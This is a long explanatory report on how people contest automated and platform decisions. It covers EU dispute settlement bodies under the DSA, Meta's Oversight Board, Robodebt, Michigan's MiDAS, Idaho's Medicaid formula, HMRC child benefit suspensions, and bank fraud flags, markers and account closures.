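Scam cases explain a little of the rise from 59% to 74%, since the rate would still have been about 71% without them. *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that reviewers found violations in 86% of more than 1,000 cases about suspected scams that platforms had left up. They reviewed nearly 5,000 cases in total. The people bringing disputes may also have changed, as campaign groups increasingly send large batches of carefully chosen cases.

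### Do platforms carry out the decisions?

Eder and colleagues compared the reports of five dispute bodies for the DSA Observatory, a research project at the University of Amsterdam. Two members of the team work for User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, and the other three work for Tremau, which sells moderation software and advice to platforms. Both organisations would benefit if platforms took dispute settlement more seriously. Still, the team's most useful figures make the dispute system look bad, and User Rights is one of the few bodies that consistently ask platforms what they did after a decision.

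User Rights measures this in two ways. Its "effectiveness" rate is the share of cases in which the content ended up as the body thought it should. This was 64.9% overall, close to 90% at TikTok and about 13% at Meta. The rate favours platforms, because it includes cases in which the body agreed with the platform and nothing changed. The second measure is the share of complainants who got what they wanted, which was 69% at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and below 7% at Meta. It counts against platforms even when the complaint was wrong. Neither measure gives the share of decisions in users' favour that a platform carried out, but at Meta that share must be low unless users there were nearly always wrong.

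Appeals Centre Europe has less information about whether platforms implement its decisions. It sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions in cases brought by three groups that campaign against hate speech, and knows of only a handful that platforms implemented. In the rest, platforms rejected the decision or did not respond. Another case concerned a TikTok video in which someone had used AI to make a newsreader appear to say false things about the war in Ukraine. The centre decided that the video broke TikTok's rules, but the video was still online in mid-April 2026.

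HateAid's 50 disputes show that the bodies can fail as well. The law gives them 90 days to decide, or 180 in exceptional cases, but only half of HateAid's disputes produced any decision. ADROIT, in Malta, decided none of 11, and the Austrian body RTR decided one of 14. In 20 disputes a body found the content illegal, and the platform then removed it in 13 of them. Four other posts disappeared while the dispute was pending, so HateAid got what it wanted in 17 of the 50. RTR partly blames the platforms, reporting that their complicated procedures for setting up an account hindered about 44% of its admissible cases.

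Results can also change quickly. In HateAid's test, Instagram and TikTok carried out every decision that User Rights made in 2024. A year later, User Rights reported a rate of about 13% for Meta, which owns Instagram.

Many of the users who did get a remedy got it without a ruling. At the start of a case, User Rights sends the complainant's argument to the platform, which can reverse its decision at once. This settled 35.8% of completed cases. The share was more than half at one platform and about 2% at another, so the result depends heavily on whether anyone at the company reads the argument. Early reversal is also the cheapest way to help a user, which raises the question of why the platform didn't reverse the decision when the user first complained to it.

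The law requires platforms to publish the number of disputes they faced, the outcomes, the time taken and the share of decisions they implemented. HateAid found gaps when it compared these reports with its own files. X reported no disputes for October 2024 to March 2025, although ADROIT said it had forwarded one of HateAid's cases to X in that period. Google reported that it had received YouTube cases but no decisions in the second half of 2024. Instagram and TikTok gave specific figures. Outsiders can't reliably compare companies' compliance until platforms and dispute bodies count the same cases in the same way.

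### Who pays for a dispute

*The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) presents a complaint from the platforms' side. It comes from the Digital Trust and Safety Partnership, which runs a working group for platforms on these disputes. All eleven certified bodies are currently free for users, and platforms pay whether they win or lose. Users choose the body, so one that charged them a fee would lose them to its competitors. The paper argues that the system therefore rewards bodies for handling many disputes, whether or not they handle them well.

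In 2018 and 2019, Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec ran an experiment that influenced the law. They had people play a game that imitated content moderation, and found that an outside dispute body made the platform's decisions more accurate. Complainants paid a fee that they got back only if they won, and the platform paid the dispute body only if the platform lost. Lawmakers kept a nominal fee for complainants as an option, but no dispute body now charges one.

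The incentive is real, and a body that competes for users might also be tempted to side with them. But the experiment also made decisions binding on the provider, and lawmakers dropped that part because they feared creating private courts. Bringing back only the fee would not reproduce the conditions that worked in the laboratory. It would also deter some people with good cases, and a platform could still ignore those who won. Paying for disputes may now be the main cost a platform bears for an avoidable mistake, which gives it at least some reason to make fewer.

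CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, asks for common standards of expertise and procedure in its *DSA Recommendations on out of court dispute settlement bodies* (2024). These would address a weakness, since the bodies differ even in the questions they decide. Appeals Centre Europe applies platforms' rules and won't decide whether a post is illegal, so it was of little use to HateAid. A newer body, Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026), opened in September to hear disputes about illegal content.

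An outside study for the European Commission, published in November 2026, found that out-of-court dispute settlement under the Digital Services Act (DSA) was working but still developing. The Commission's page for the study, *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, lists five problem areas: which platform decisions are eligible, how platforms share information, how they tell users about the dispute settlement bodies, who pays, and whether platforms implement the bodies' decisions.

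### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta created and funds the Oversight Board, which picks a small number of cases from the appeals it receives, so most people who appeal to it never get a decision. Meta has committed to following the Board's rulings on individual posts. The Board also issues policy opinions and tracks its recommendations, which Meta has to answer but may reject (Oversight Board, 2024).

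One of the Oversight Board's first cases concerned a Brazilian Instagram post about breast cancer symptoms, which software had removed as nudity. Meta restored the post once the Board selected the case, but the Board still ruled on it in January 2021. It recommended that Meta improve the software's ability to detect text on images, so that it would recognise posts about breast cancer. Such a change can protect people who never appeal. By contrast, the Czech photographer's victory restored one photograph, and Appeals Centre Europe doesn't include general comments on policy in its decisions.

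Appeals Centre Europe started with a grant from the trust that administers the Board, and its chief executive, Thomas Hughes, used to direct the Board's administration. There is little sign that these ties have made the centre lenient towards Meta. In its report, the centre criticises Meta for withholding thousands of files.

A dispute body can still expose a pattern of errors, but someone else has to act on it. The Slovak group digiQ brought the centre posts attacking Roma people, migrants and other minorities, most of them in Slovak. Platforms' automated filters had missed many of them. Reviewers overturned the platform's decision in 84% of the digiQ cases they could examine, which suggests that the filters handle Slovak badly. The centre can't order a platform to fix a filter, so it sent examples to the Commission for a report on systemic risks. The Commission can enforce the law against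 the largest platforms. In December 2026 it also began a wider evaluation of the law. The evaluation will cover both internal complaints and out-of-court disputes, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026).

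## How have public agencies handled challenges to automated decisions?

A public agency that gets a decision wrong can stop the money a family lives on or demand years of payments back, while a platform that ignores a ruling usually leaves a post wrongly up or wrongly removed. Courts, auditors and inquiries can make agencies open their files, so agencies' failures are better documented than those of platforms. Four of the best-known failures come from Australia, Michigan, Idaho and the UK. People could appeal in all four cases, but appeals alone didn't fix any of the systems.

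### Australia: averaging a year's wages

Australia's robo-debt scheme continued after a tribunal had overturned some of its debts. Benefits in Australia depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the scheme took a person's annual income from tax records and averaged it over the fortnights. Officials based the debt on the difference between this average and the income the person had reported while on benefits, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*.

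Suppose Maya earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the tax year, then loses her job. She claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no income. To keep the numbers simple, say the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100. With no earnings, she is entitled to the full A$500 each time. But her income for the year is A$26,000, so the scheme's calculation goes like this:

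Average income = 26,000 / 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

Benefit due = 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$50 a fortnight

Debt = 13 × (500 − 50) = A$5,850

Maya owes nothing. The method would have worked if she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight of the year. In *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, published in The Conversation, Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the royal commission on the scheme, points out that many people on benefits don't have steady earnings. Students are especially likely to be affected because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

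To clear the debt, Maya has to show when she earned the money. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, people often had to find payslips and bank statements from several years earlier, although the department had the power to demand those documents itself. The scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year, so a former employer might have closed by the time a notice arrived.

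The department's request for old payslips gave Maya a chance to correct a mistake, but it also made her responsible for evidence the department needed. Someone with an annual income of A$26,000 could owe thousands of dollars or nothing, depending on how much they earned each fortnight, so the department had no proof of a debt until somebody checked the fortnightly figures. It left Maya to supply them, and if she couldn't, the debt stood.

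Officials had warnings about Australia's Robodebt scheme from the start. In early 2015, according to the legal magazine LSJ, the social services department raised the need for a change in the law, but the proposal that went to cabinet did not disclose the plan to use income averaging. By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), yet the government kept raising debts based solely on averaging until November 2019.

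A tribunal could cancel Maya's debt, but that didn't help other people in her position. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) therefore recommended a system for bringing tribunal cases with wider legal importance to the attention of senior officials. It also recommended publishing important first-instance decisions so that other people could use them, and pausing debt recovery while someone disputes the debt.

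### Michigan: fraud by default

Michigan's unemployment agency also averaged people's earnings, and it treated discrepancies with what they had reported as fraud. Its software, MiDAS, started in October 2013 and examined claims up to six years old. *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), a decision by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, describes the plaintiffs' account of how it worked, which the judges had to accept as true at that stage of the case. By that account, if someone had wages in a quarter but reported no income for one of its weeks, the software treated her report as a lie.

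It then sent her a questionnaire that didn't explain what the agency suspected. The form asked whether she had intentionally given false information, and why she had believed she was entitled to benefits. One possible answer was "I needed the money". If she chose the wrong answer, or didn't reply within ten days, the software classified her case as deliberate fraud. She then owed the benefits plus a penalty of four times their value.

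The questionnaire went to her online benefits account, which she might not have opened since her last claim, and no letter or email told her to look there. She had 30 days to appeal the finding, but the plaintiffs alleged that most people learned of it too late. They also cited the state auditor, who found that the agency left more than 90% of helpline calls unanswered. Staff could step in at any stage except the creation of the questionnaire, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, but the software could also move a case through the stages by itself.

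Later evidence from *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* complicates this account. By 2023, only four plaintiffs remained. All four had received questionnaires and notices, and none had lost benefits that the agency was still paying. Michigan also let them ask the agency to reconsider, then appeal to an administrative law judge, an appeals commission and the state courts, though these options were useless to anyone who never saw the notice. The appeals court ruled for two agency supervisors because no earlier case clearly made the agency's procedures unlawful, but it didn't decide whether the forms were good enough.

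People who did appeal the fraud findings made by Michigan's automated unemployment system usually won. The state auditor found that only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024) reports that when people challenged the accusations, lawyers discovered that the agency had no evidence to support them.

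Most of the mistakes affected people who hadn't appealed. The agency eventually reviewed more than 62,000 such cases, reversed about 44,000 of them and refunded $20.8 million (WKAR, 2017). A better-known error rate, 93%, comes from an earlier review of only some of the 53,633 cases that MiDAS had flagged (Michigan Public, *State review*, 2016). In a later batch of about 28,000 cases, the agency was reversing 47.5% of those it had reviewed (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). The 93% rate therefore can't be applied to the whole system, but even the lower rate is far too high for accusations of fraud.

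The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped letting software decide fraud cases in August 2015. It also began to delay collection while someone appeals a fraud finding. In January 2024, a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people. By then, Carr writes, some had lost their homes or gone bankrupt, which a refund of benefits doesn't undo.

### Idaho: hearing officers who couldn't change a budget

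The dispute in Idaho was about a formula for setting Medicaid budgets. The state's programme pays for services that let adults with developmental disabilities live at home instead of in an institution. An assessor interviews each person and enters their needs into a form, and software uses the entries to calculate a yearly budget. In one example from the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the software started a woman's budget at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and continued through the rest of the form.

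When budgets fell in 2011, the notices didn't explain why. Idaho also refused at first to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret, according to the ACLU of Idaho, whose lawyers helped bring the case. People could hardly dispute their new budgets without knowing what had changed since the previous year.

The lawsuit forced the state to reveal how it had built the formula. Staff had started with 3,512 records, but many had missing data, unknown ID numbers or absurd values, such as a budget of $24 million for one person. The software could use only 733 of them, or 21%. (The judge put the unused share at 66%, which seems to leave out the first 1,300 or so records that staff discarded.) The state expected the formula to give 10–15% of people too little. It knew the formula needed updating every year but hadn't updated it, and during the lawsuit its lawyers advised it to stop testing altogether.

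Idaho once let people ask for a human to reconsider their budget, a fairly effective remedy that raised 62% of budgets. After the state abolished that step, either of two programme managers could raise a budget, but only if the person's "health and safety" required it. Nobody had defined that phrase, and the managers gave no reasons when they refused. A hearing officer could send a rejected service plan back to the official who had rejected it, but couldn't change the budget or approve the services.

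The department also banned the assessor's scoring booklet from hearings because a publisher held the copyright. Assessors copied scores by hand from page to page and added them up, and an error of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Without the booklet, nobody could prove such an error. The judge decided that the risk of wrongful cuts outweighed the publisher's concerns, which the state could address by showing only the relevant pages and keeping them confidential.

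Many participants couldn't have managed an appeal in any case. The court counted 859 who had no legal guardian and didn't live with a close relative. When a lawyer asked how the department made sure people without support could appeal, a programme manager answered, "I'm not aware that we do anything." The judge ordered the department to find each person a competent helper before it confirmed a cut. He also ordered it to define "health and safety", allow the booklet as evidence and test the formula regularly. In the meantime, an injunction kept budgets at their earlier level.

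Replacing the formula has taken far longer than winning the case. The state agreed to finish a fair system by 2020 and then missed a court deadline in 2022, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025). It had wanted to switch to a new assessment whose publisher also kept the manual from participants, and ACLU of Idaho (2023) reports that a judge found this unconstitutional too. In September 2025 the state was still choosing a tool. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) found that delay was a common response in the 43 AI disputes they studied. They advise challengers to treat carrying out a victory as a separate stage and to keep up the pressure during it. They chose well-documented disputes, so their study can't show how often agencies simply comply.

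### The UK: suspending first and asking afterwards

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents who move abroad usually lose it, but some don't report the move. In August 2025 HMRC began using airline passenger data from the Home Office to look for parents who seemed to have been away for at least 12 weeks. By the end of October it had opened 23,794 enquiries, suspending the family's payments at the start of each one, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

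The data recorded plans to travel, which people sometimes cancel. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry* reports that Sharna Vincent's family couldn't take a trip to Portugal in October 2023 because of a serious illness, and that she received a letter from HMRC two years later. The data also covered only flights, so a parent who flew from Belfast and came home through Ireland, across the land border, seemed never to have returned.

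The letter announced the suspension and gave parents a month to prove they lived in the UK. HMRC asked for return tickets, three months of bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a summary of medical records. Parents who had never boarded the plane had no return ticket to send. Parents whose trip was to a European Economic Area (EEA) country also received a 73-question form that HMRC had not tested on anyone.

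HMRC already held better evidence in its payroll records, which show whether a person is still working in the UK. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff checked these records before contacting anyone and cleared 527 of 4,183 people. HMRC used temporary staff for the full launch and judged the check too complicated for them, so a workshop of operational and policy staff moved it to the end of the process. No senior official was responsible for approving the change. After teaching the temporary staff a simpler version of the check, HMRC cleared 5,327 families and restored their payments automatically.

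By April 2026 HMRC had confirmed that 38% of the families were ineligible and cleared 59%. The remaining cases were still open. The 59% may include some people who had moved, because HMRC had started to accept confirmation by phone without documents. The payroll check would not have prevented every mistake either. If HMRC had removed those 5,327 families first, 48% of the remaining suspensions would still have affected people it later found eligible, compared with 39% in the pilot.

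HMRC told the auditors that it had not used automated decision-making, because staff decided to suspend each payment. But those staff were acting on a computer match, and without the payroll check they had little evidence that could contradict it. A loan officer would face the same difficulty if he had to review Ines's refusal using only the supplier's file.

The fault came to light mainly through telephone calls. HMRC handled 132 calls in the week of 15 September and 2,156 in the week of 13 October, around the time it realised that it had to act. HMRC's count of formal complaints about child benefit had not risen, but the same parents were also contacting journalists and members of parliament. HMRC opened 5,240 new enquiries in the week of 20 October, more than in any other week, and stopped opening new ones at the end of the month.

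HMRC then redesigned the process, and restarted it in March 2026 with 50 new cases a week.

| | 2024 pilot | 2025 launch | 2026 relaunch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll check | Before contact | Moved to the end | Before contact |
| Payments stop | At once | At once | After a month without a reply |
| Questions on first form | 14 | 73 for EEA trips, 18 for others | 15 |
| Travel data | Flights | Flights | Flights, ferries and trains |
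| Period searched | 12 months | Five years | – |

Nobody had planned the change to five years, and HMRC noticed it only after the launch. As a result, the search could flag a parent for a trip taken before the child was born. In the relaunch, HMRC removes those cases before it contacts anyone. In a letter to Parliament in September, HMRC (2026) accepted that it had made errors and promised to carry out all the auditors' recommendations.

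### Canada and Amsterdam: planning for review

Canada tries to settle some of these choices before a system starts. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, requires federal departments to answer a questionnaire about each planned system. The answers determine which of four impact levels the system falls under, from brief, easily reversed effects to permanent ones. Software may decide alone at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher ones. The duty to explain decisions also becomes stricter as the level rises. At every level, the department must tell people how they can challenge a decision.

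This is a sensible way to match the effort to the harm, but the rule about human decisions would not have stopped HMRC's suspensions, because staff decided each one. Telling people about existing remedies would have helped little in Idaho, because the hearing officer couldn't raise a budget. The directive's other requirements, to check the data before launch and monitor the results afterwards, address what went wrong in both places more directly.

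Rules like these also depend on agencies following them. Michigan's auditor found that the unemployment agency had failed to give people accused of fraud proper notice in 2014, according to Open Minds. In the UK, a cross-government board approved HMRC's use of the travel data after seeing the pilot results. HMRC didn't tell the board that it was dropping the early payroll check, and the terms of the approval didn't require it to. The National Audit Office reports that the board now asks agencies every year whether they have changed anything. An annual question would still have come too late for most of the families, whose payments stopped within about three months.

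From 10 December 2026, an amendment to Australia's privacy law will require agencies and many companies to disclose in their privacy policies when they use personal information in automated decisions that could significantly affect people. This should help people find out that software was involved. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme had asked for more, including a clear path to review, business rules that independent experts could examine, and a body with the power to audit automated decisions.

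A driver who objects to a parking fine on Amsterdam's website can see the photographs behind it. This can make the dispute simpler, because she and the city are arguing about the same evidence. Maya had no such evidence, because the department had never obtained records of her fortnightly pay. But Amsterdam's method would be harder to apply to a question such as where a family lives, because a parking fine concerns only one moment in one place.

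### Which design choices made the difference?

The HMRC case is the best comparison because the same agency used much the same data under different procedures. The payroll check spared people an enquiry but took some staff time. Robo-debt had no equivalent step, although the department could have demanded payroll records from employers before it claimed a debt. An agency should look up what it can before it asks the public, especially if the agency has legal powers to obtain records and the public doesn't.

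It also matters whether payments continue while people reply. Continuing them can cost little, even though some of the money goes to people who aren't entitled to it. Child benefit is £27.05 a week for a first child and £17.90 for each further one. If HMRC had paid the 9,010 ineligible families for four more weeks and never recovered the money, it would have lost about £1 million if each had one child, or £1.6 million if each had two. HMRC estimates that the 2025 exercise saved £60 million. The extra payments would have given more than 14,000 families four weeks to reply before losing any income.

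Idaho's experience suggests that a reviewer's power matters more than the number of review stages. In the old reconsideration step, a person reviewed the software's figure and often raised the budget. The system that replaced it let people request an internal review, a hearing and an appeal to the director, and then go to court, but most were unlikely to be able to use these options without help.

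Agencies also need to notice errors that nobody appeals. HMRC could have spotted the problem sooner by treating a rise in calls as a warning, and it could have phoned a small sample of families before expanding the scheme. It now makes follow-up calls, and a separate team checks how staff handled each case. Michigan's agency would have had to recheck the cases itself, because calls went unanswered and notices went unread. It eventually did this for the 44,000 cases it reversed.

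## How can people contest fraud flags and frozen accounts?

HMRC stopped one benefit while parents looked for their documents, whereas a bank that freezes an account can cut off someone's wages, benefits and savings all at once, including the money they need for rent or a lawyer.

Suppose Ines sells her motorbike to a stranger for €3,000 and withdraws most of the money the next day. Her bank's monitoring software compares each payment with her past behaviour and with patterns from known frauds. A large payment from a stranger followed by a quick withdrawal is typical of a money mule, someone who lets criminals move stolen money through their account, so the software flags Ines. The bank holds the payment or freezes the whole account while an employee investigates. The employee may ask her for evidence before releasing the money or closing the account. A flag can also come from outside the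 bank, for example if the buyer paid with stolen money and the victim's bank reports it.

Ines may not learn about the freeze until her card fails in a shop. Her first chance to contest it is the bank's request for evidence, if she gets one. The Financial Ombudsman Service, a free UK body that settles complaints against financial firms, describes a typical sequence in its decision *DRN-6221324*. A Santander customer received transfers in July 2025 that turned out to come from a scam. Santander restricted his account and asked why he was entitled to the money. When it got no answer, it recorded him in a shared fraud database as complicit, so somebody who overlooks such a request could lose much more than one account.

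### What does the bank suspect?

The evidence that would help Ines depends on the bank's reason for acting.

| Reason | What the bank believes | What could change its mind |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud against the customer | A thief is using her card or login. | Proof of her identity, and a list of the payments she made herself |
| Fraud by the customer | She lied in an application or knowingly took stolen money. | Original documents, such as the contract for the motorbike |
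| Money laundering | Her money may come from crime. | Proof of where the money came from, if the bank asks for it |
| Commercial or reputational reasons | She costs too much to serve, or dealing with her could embarrass the bank. | Often nothing, because the bank isn't alleging any fact that she could disprove |

The first two are easy to confuse because stolen money passes through the account in both. Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* calls the first "facility takeover" and a common form of the second "misuse of facility", which is misuse by the genuine account holder. Ines could clear up a suspected takeover by proving her identity, but that wouldn't help if the bank thinks she is a money mule.

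### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a bank has 100,000 accounts and one in every 1,000 is fraudulent. Its software catches 90% of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It therefore flags 90 of the 100 fraudulent accounts and 999 of the 99,900 honest ones:

Share of flags that are wrong = 999 / (999 + 90) ≈ 0.92

About 92% of the flags are wrong, even though the software wrongly flags only 1% of honest accounts. Fraud is so rare that these false flags far outnumber the correct ones. For even half the flags to be right, the software could wrongly flag only about 0.09% of honest accounts.

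An operator that treats a flag as a finding, as Michigan did with MiDAS, will therefore accuse many innocent people. Investigation helps a great deal. If employees clear 95% of the honest customers and mistakenly clear 10% of the fraudsters, 50 honest people and 81 fraudsters remain flagged. But freezing every account as soon as the software flags it leaves 999 honest people without access to their money during the investigation, while waiting for the result gives 90 fraudsters time to move theirs.

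Real banks don't publish the figures needed for this calculation. According to *FOI2025/01717*, a freedom of information response from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, banks and building societies recorded 1,684,712 internal reports of suspicion in 2024/25. They sent 620,872 reports to the National Crime Agency, equal to 37% of that number. The other reports weren't necessarily mistakes, and a report to the agency doesn't prove a crime.

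The FCA's *Information on annual financial crime data return* (2026) shows that retail and wholesale banks ended 453,230 customer relationships for financial crime reasons that year, ten times as many as in 2016/17. In *Debanking skyrockets to record high*, O'Donnell (2026) quotes the trade body UK Finance as saying that banks close accounts "only after extensive review and investigation", and a researcher as saying that nobody believes all these customers are criminals. The regulator's count can't show whether the closures were justified because it doesn't include the results of any independent check.

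### Why banks keep their reasons secret

In the UK, bank staff commit a crime if they tell a customer about a suspicious activity report when doing so is likely to harm an investigation. US law also forbids banks to tell the people involved about such a report. If a UK bank suspects that a payment involves criminal money, it can ask the National Crime Agency for consent before making it. The customer would see only that the payment hadn't gone through. Banks and building societies made 32,821 requests for consent in 2024/25.

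There are good reasons for this secrecy. A launderer who learned of a report could empty the account, warn accomplices or threaten the employee who wrote it. Even without a report, a fraudster who learns what triggered a flag can avoid it next time, and may have dozens of accounts to experiment with. The money may also belong to a victim, who could lose it if the bank warned the account holder first.

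Secrecy harms honest customers. Ines has the contract for her motorbike at home, but she won't think to send it if she doesn't know which payment is the problem. Secrecy can also make small problems hard to solve. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6033588*, Barclays closed a man's accounts immediately in May 2025. He visited a branch more than once but couldn't get an explanation or his balance of just over £10.

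A bank can often ask about a payment without revealing whether it has reported anybody. If it asks "What was the €3,000 for?", a mule learns that the bank has noticed the payment, but not how, and Ines learns what she has to prove. Revolut sent one customer such a questionnaire about two payments, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6267289*. He replied that they were gifts. Revolut closed his account. It also put him in a fraud database, which he discovered only when he tried to open an account elsewhere.

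### How a marker spreads

That database belongs to Cifas, whose members include banks and lenders. They recorded more than 444,000 cases in 2025 and prevented £2.4 billion in losses, according to Cifas' *Fraudscape 2026* (2026). Nearly three-quarters of the cases involved identity fraud or hijacked accounts. A marker for misuse of facility or a false application, by contrast, identifies the person as the suspect, and members can see it for six years.

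One mortgage case shows why lenders want to share this information. After lending to Mr B, MPowered Mortgages concluded that someone had altered his bank statements, and it recorded a marker. The Financial Ombudsman Service obtained the originals from his bank and found, for example, that a payment to a gambling website had been changed to a payment to a supermarket (*DRN-5951161*). Another lender would reasonably want to check this applicant's documents carefully.

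MPowered didn't tell Mr B about the marker, and he learned of it after other lenders had turned him down. The ombudsman held that the firm didn't have to tell him, because its privacy notice had said it might share information with fraud databases. Cifas tells members to treat a marker as a reason for more checks and not to refuse people automatically. People who don't know they have a marker can't tell whether a lender has followed that advice.

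According to Cifas' *Disputing information held about you*, a person disputing a marker must first complain to the firm that filed it, which has up to eight weeks to answer. Cifas can then review the case, usually within a month, after which the person can go to the ombudsman. The ombudsman decides only whether the firm had clear, relevant and rigorous evidence that gave it reasonable grounds to believe a fraud had taken place, not whether the person committed fraud.

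The Financial Ombudsman Service applied this test in *DRN-5972798*, where a man said he had sold a piece of business equipment for £13,156. HSBC had recorded a marker because it was told the payment was fraudulent, but it couldn't produce the fraud report. The Service told HSBC to remove the marker and pay him £200. He had supplied his invoice very late, but the bank was responsible for having evidence when it accused him.

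The same test can leave an innocent person without a remedy. Volkswagen Financial Services recorded a marker against a car dealer after receiving a finance application in his name with altered bank statements. He found out when his bank told him it would close his account. He suspected a fraudster had reused documents from his earlier business loan applications. In *DRN-6096637*, the Financial Ombudsman Service accepted that this was possible but upheld the marker, partly because the driving licence matched his and the applicant's video selfie appeared to show him. The ombudsman also warned him that if he proved someone else had applied, he would probably lose the right to complain to the service, because he would never have been the lender's customer. He could still take new evidence to the lender or Cifas.

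There seem to be no recent public figures on how often people get markers removed. In June 2025, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, refused a request for statistics on such complaints (*IC-390844-H7K1*, 2025). Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* reports more than 13,000 money-mule filings in the first half of 2026, 69% more than a year earlier. A new filing category explains part of the increase. The article also reports that 57% of mule cases involved people under 30.

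### Bank of America's fraud filter

In 2020 Bank of America paid unemployment benefits onto prepaid debit cards for 12 American states. If a cardholder reported a payment she hadn't made, staff could compare its location with her address, look at footage from a cash machine or call her. These reports surged during the pandemic. Thieves were stealing from genuine cardholders, and criminals who had obtained benefits were filing false reports to get more money, according to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million*.

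According to CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022), the bank responded by running the claims through a filter with three indicators from 28 September 2020. If a claim met any of them, the bank automatically decided that no error had occurred and froze the account. A woman who reported the theft of $200 could therefore lose access to all her benefits. In an internal presentation that month, the bank acknowledged that identifying fraud would require a detailed review of individual accounts, but called this "unmanageable" with so many claims. The bank also applied the filter to more than 11,000 Californian claims that it had already paid, and took the money back.

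Californians had great difficulty contesting the result. The bank rejected their claims in letters that didn't mention the freeze. In December, it began sending a separate letter days after the freeze, but some people never received one. To regain access, cardholders generally had to prove their identity to the state's employment department, which had resolved only 1% of incoming calls in August. The bank hadn't told the department about the filter. The bank made exceptions only for hardship complaints that reached its executives through a politician, a lawyer or legal aid group, or the media. Some people went months without their benefits, and some were evicted or had their cars repossessed.

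In March 2021 the bank replaced the freeze with a block, which it lifted once a cardholder verified their identity with the bank itself. It kept using the filter to reject claims until June. According to the order, the bank rejected about 188,000 claims without further investigation. The order doesn't report how many false claims the filter stopped, so nobody can calculate an error rate from it.

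The bank settled in July 2022 without admitting or denying the findings. This was more than a year too late to prevent an eviction in late 2020. The bank paid the CFPB a penalty of $100 million, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2022), which supervises national banks, imposed another $125 million. The bank also had to find the affected people, including those who no longer had a card, and compensate them for the disputed payments, plus a lump sum for the harm caused by the freeze. People with larger losses could send evidence to an independent administrator, but nobody had to appeal to get the basic payment.

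The order bars the bank from rejecting these claims or freezing these accounts "solely" because of an automated filter. The word "solely" leaves the same loophole that Green found in other rules. But the order also requires the bank to consider all relevant information, including its own records, and to let Californians verify their identity at a branch.

### New rules on account closures in the UK

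HM Treasury's *Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* require banks and payment firms to give customers at least 90 days' notice before closing an account. The notice must explain the reasons in enough detail for the customer to understand them, and must explain how to complain. The rules apply to contracts made on or after 28 April 2026. For older contracts, the minimum notice is still two months, and firms have no general duty to give reasons.

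A bank needn't notify a customer that it is ending their contract if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has used the account for a serious crime, which includes fraud and money laundering. An earlier draft of the rules required reasonable belief. HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2025) says that the government lowered the standard after the industry objected that it would be too hard to meet. Because the rules only cover ending a contract, they don't limit how long a bank can freeze an account.

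The Financial Ombudsman Service received 3,858 complaints about account closures in 2023/24, up 44%, and upheld 36% of them, compared with 27% or less in earlier years, according to City AM's *Business ‘debanking’ complaints nearly double in a year*. Banks and building societies ended 421,116 relationships for financial crime reasons in the same year, so very few of those customers can have complained to the ombudsman. Later figures don't separate closures from other complaints. The ombudsman upheld 26% of all complaints between April and June 2026, or 30% excluding those about motor finance commission, according to its *Financial Ombudsman received 53,600 cases*.

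### The American debanking order

American politicians have focused on account closures for political or reputational reasons, often called debanking. In August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling regulators to remove "reputational risk" from their guidance to banks (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2025). The order also told them to review banks' past and current policies and take remedial action, including fines (Texas Bankers Association, *Trump signs executive order to curb de-banking practices*).

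In October 2026, the OCC reported that all nine of the largest national banks it supervises had policies between 2020 and September 2025 that may have led them to deny or limit services because of customers' beliefs or lawful business. The restricted industries included coal and firearms. In Newsroom America's *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026), the head of the OCC calls this "irrefutable evidence" that the banks discriminated. Policies that may have led to refusals fall short of irrefutable evidence, and experts quoted in Compliance Week's *Banking experts see Trump’s fingerprints on OCC’s ‘debanking’ report* (2026) saw political motives in the report. The CFPB has also promised to act against discriminatory debanking, although Law360's *CFPB's Debanking Push Puts Enforcement Reset To The Test* questions whether it has the authority.

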